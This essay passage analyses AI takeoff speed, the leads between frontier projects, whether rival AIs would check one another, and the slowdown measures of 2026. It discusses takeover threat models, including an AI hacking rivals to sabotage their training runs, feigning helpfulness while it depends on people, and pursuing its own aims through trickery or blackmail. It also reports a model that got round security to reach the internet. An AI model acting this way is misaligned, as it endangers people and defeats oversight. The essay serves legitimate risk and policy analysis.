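| 1 year | 3 | About 59,000 |

If the rival then automated its own research and sped up just as much, the gap would stay at 243 until the leader began to run out of improvements.

The gap also determines whether rivals can protect themselves by joining forces. At today's pace, two companies each six months behind can together run slightly more AI workers than the leader. After the sprint, even ten such companies together could run only about a twenty-fourth as many as the leader.

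But a lead in efficiency doesn't yet give the company more power. It has 243 times as many AI workers per chip as its rival, but they may be no more intelligent than the rival's, and many would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments. A government could also still send police to the company's data centres or cut off their electricity.

The size of the lead would also vary by field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will speed up most in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. The leader might be years ahead in software but only a few months ahead in making drones.

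A leading AI would also lose its advantage if its rival kept improving, so it would have to use that advantage to do something lasting first. The quickest option is probably hacking, which needs no factories. An AI that broke into rival companies and secretly sabotaged their training runs could extend a six-month lead to several years. The longer lead would not put the AI in power, but it would give the AI more time to acquire what it lacked.

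### Could one project win a slower takeoff?

Many people who expect a gradual takeoff think no project could get far enough ahead to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) summarises their view that AI would spread among many projects through trade and theft, as industrial technology did, and that coalitions would form against any front-runner. But he argues from historical cases that one project could still gain a decisive advantage.

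His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a soft takeoff as roughly like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, thirty years of industrial progress would take between about four months and three years. That much progress can make a huge military difference. The German army of 1939, for example, would have had tanks and bombers against the cavalry of 1910. A lead of a few months might therefore be enough for dominance even if nobody's progress was sudden.

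But the army of 1939 relied on the economy of its time. In 1910 it could not have bought enough fuel or spare parts, and its enemies could have blockaded it. An AI project with designs thirty years ahead of everyone else's might similarly struggle to find factories that could make them. The lead could also shrink as progress sped up, because AI would also help rivals copy and spy faster. Kokotajlo wrote that one of his own key arguments had an important flaw, and offered an improved version.

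A slower takeoff makes a single winner less likely, though still possible, because it gives rivals more chances to copy the leader and governments more chances to intervene.

### Time for people and time for machines

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the technological and political changes of the past century happened ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later said that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

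Speeding up technology does not speed up people's thinking or the timetables of parliaments and courts. AI advisers could help, but someone would still have to read the advice and decide whether to trust it. A fast takeoff would therefore make bad decisions more likely even if the AI had no hostile aims.

The AI would also be short of time. On the rough figures given earlier, the number of robots would have to double three or four times before they could run the industries AI depends on. That would take three or four years if the number doubled annually, so a superintelligence that arrived in 2027 might need people until at least 2030. It would also have had no time to win the trust of generals and ministers, or to become part of the systems they rely on.

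So people would still have some leverage after takeoff ended, but they might not use it. A superintelligence that needed robots would have a strong reason to seem helpful, and people would want robots for their own purposes. If the superintelligence found a way to build robots much faster, people would have even less time to use their leverage.

A twenty-year takeoff would give people time to pass laws, test safeguards and learn from small failures. It would also give them time to put AI in charge of power grids, banks and weapons. By the end, the AI might not need to seize anything, because people would have gradually given it most of the control it needed.

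Takeoff may be most dangerous if it starts slowly and finishes fast. Suppose AI stays near the human level until 2045, when robots do most of the work in factories and armies. If it then became superintelligent within a month, people would have as little time to respond as in the fast case, and the AI would have far more machines to use. A late takeoff could still be safer if people spent the extra years learning how to make AI trustworthy, or kept the most important machines under separate human control.

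### Would rival AIs keep one another in check?

Robin Hanson expects firms to sell and copy one another's inventions, which would lead to many AI systems of similar ability. If one of them tried to seize power, the others could help people stop it. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, attributes a similar idea to Christiano, that the runners-up would have AI nearly as capable as the leader's and so could fight back fairly well. Such resistance would work best in a slow takeoff, because the gaps between rivals would be smaller.

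OpenAI is relying partly on this kind of defence. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to protect people from other AI. He expects some agents to pursue their own aims and to get people's help through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. But a more capable defender is more dangerous if it is disloyal, and Pachocki thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

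A more optimistic argument from game theory and biology, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that even AI systems with bad goals would probably not attack people, because powerful agents with conflicting aims usually cooperate with, avoid or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys, for example, let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. People could wipe out most jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else. Attacks also tend to become harder and more dangerous for the attacker as they go on, because desperate victims fight back. Greater ability would make conquest easier for an AI, but it would also make cooperation and avoidance easier, so on this view there is no reason to expect more conquest than usual.

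That last step doesn't follow, because an AI's choice depends on which option has the smallest drawbacks, and greater ability may reduce some drawbacks much more than others. If people could no longer retaliate, attacking them would lose its main drawback, while trading with them would still mean giving something up. The examples also leave out many losers, such as the species people have driven extinct. People drove most of these species extinct without setting out to, mainly by taking land the species needed.

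Even if powerful AI systems tend to be peaceful, some could still attempt conquest. If each of 100 systems had an independent 1% chance of trying, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would. People would then be relying on the others to stop it.

Those systems might keep the peace with one another and still not look after people. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. Over the next thirty years they took almost the whole continent without going to war with one another over it. AI systems could likewise avoid war by dividing up energy and land among themselves, and they wouldn't need to hate people or plot together beforehand to do it.

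It is unclear whether AIs would side with one another against people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but they were working on similar problems and belonged to one company. Systems from rival companies might have less in common, though they might also have similar flaws because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Competition among AIs should make it harder for one to dominate the others, but it protects people only if some of the strongest systems are loyal to people, or if the AIs still need something that people can withhold.

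### How quickly did people react in 2026?

Companies and governments had several warnings in the second half of 2026. In July, the month of the Hugging Face attack, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said nobody yet had the tools to do this, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

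The companies reacted within weeks, sometimes within hours. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI paused some of its development after the attack. When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model got round security measures to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

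On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. The main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving AI's abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay.

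The American government has moved more slowly. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, about eleven weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The accord recommends outside checks but has no legal force. The government also agreed to set up a line with China for reporting AI incidents. Two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September, and Common Dreams reports that politicians were still calling for such a ban in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei offers only an "early outline" of a possible federal law.

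Eleven weeks is fast for a government. But if AI progressed ten times as fast as it does now, it would make about two years' worth of progress at today's rate in that time, and there would still be only a voluntary agreement.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the voluntary measures. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it begins. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in an investor filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn, though it held back some newer models until it had better protection against misuse. Amodei had promised that independent evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*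 says that AI companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their secrets.

If software efficiency triples each year, a six-week delay at today's pace puts a company behind by a factor of only about 1.14. If everyone were moving ten times as fast, the same delay would put it behind by a factor of about 3.6. The companies have shown that they will slow down when they lose fairly little ground by it, which is weaker evidence that they would do so during a fast takeoff. OpenAI already says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

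Slowing down together would reduce that disadvantage, but it might be illegal, because a court could treat competitors that simply agreed to hold back as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. Some powerful people also oppose the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, does not think the industry needs to slow down.

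Two of the new proposals would slow self-improvement directly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait about 60 to 90 days. These waits would set a minimum time between generations, so new models could improve their successors at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait and about four times with a 90-day wait. Companies could still use older models in the meantime, or label their work as safety research, which is exempt. But because the wait repeats with each generation, it would add more total delay as the loop gets faster, while a single six-week delay would add six weeks at any pace.

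### Is the intelligence explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

Noah Smith argued in November 2026 that people spend too much time debating whether an intelligence explosion is near. If one is possible, he thinks it will happen, and slowing progress will barely help. Halving the pace of AI might delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could enforce one. He also thinks alignment research wouldn't help, because human researchers would fall behind and a superintelligent AI would decide its own values.

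He also doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than what is already happening. AI's leap in mathematics took only about three years, and nobody calls that an explosion. Even at the present pace, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

Smith is right that steady progress could be dangerous. People could hand over their armies and power grids to AI without an intelligence explosion, and the change might not feel gradual. He points out that firms tend to adopt a technology quickly once it becomes worth buying, as they did with electricity. If robots became cheaper than soldiers, an army might replace most of its soldiers within a few years, even though the robots had been improving slowly for decades. Limits on automating armies would be useful however fast AI improved.

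But he dismisses the value of delay too quickly. Governments took eleven weeks to produce a voluntary accord in 2026, so two to five more years could be enough to pass a law, negotiate with China or secure data centres against theft. The extra time might also affect which AI begins the explosion. If later systems inherit their aims from earlier ones, alignment work done beforehand could matter a great deal. Nobody has shown whether aims would survive so many rounds of redesign.

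People can influence the speed of an explosion while they still control the chips, though Smith treats it as something they can only postpone. The speed depends on how quickly each generation of AI can help build the next. In the earlier example, a leader with a six-month head start moved ten times as fast as before and ended up 243 times as efficient as its rival. If waiting periods had limited the leader to five times the old pace, it would have ended up about 16 times as efficient. A coalition of rivals might be able to match that, and governments would have twice as long to respond to each step.

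This would work only if nearly all the leading projects obeyed the limit, including those in China. "AI 2040", a plan by Kokotajlo and his co-authors for delaying superintelligence, proposes that the United States and China let each other see much more of their AI research, as Lawfare describes. That may be politically impossible, but Smith himself thinks people could arrange a slowdown if they were frightened enough. A slowdown that included the self-improvement loop would change how an intelligence explosion unfolded as well as when it began.
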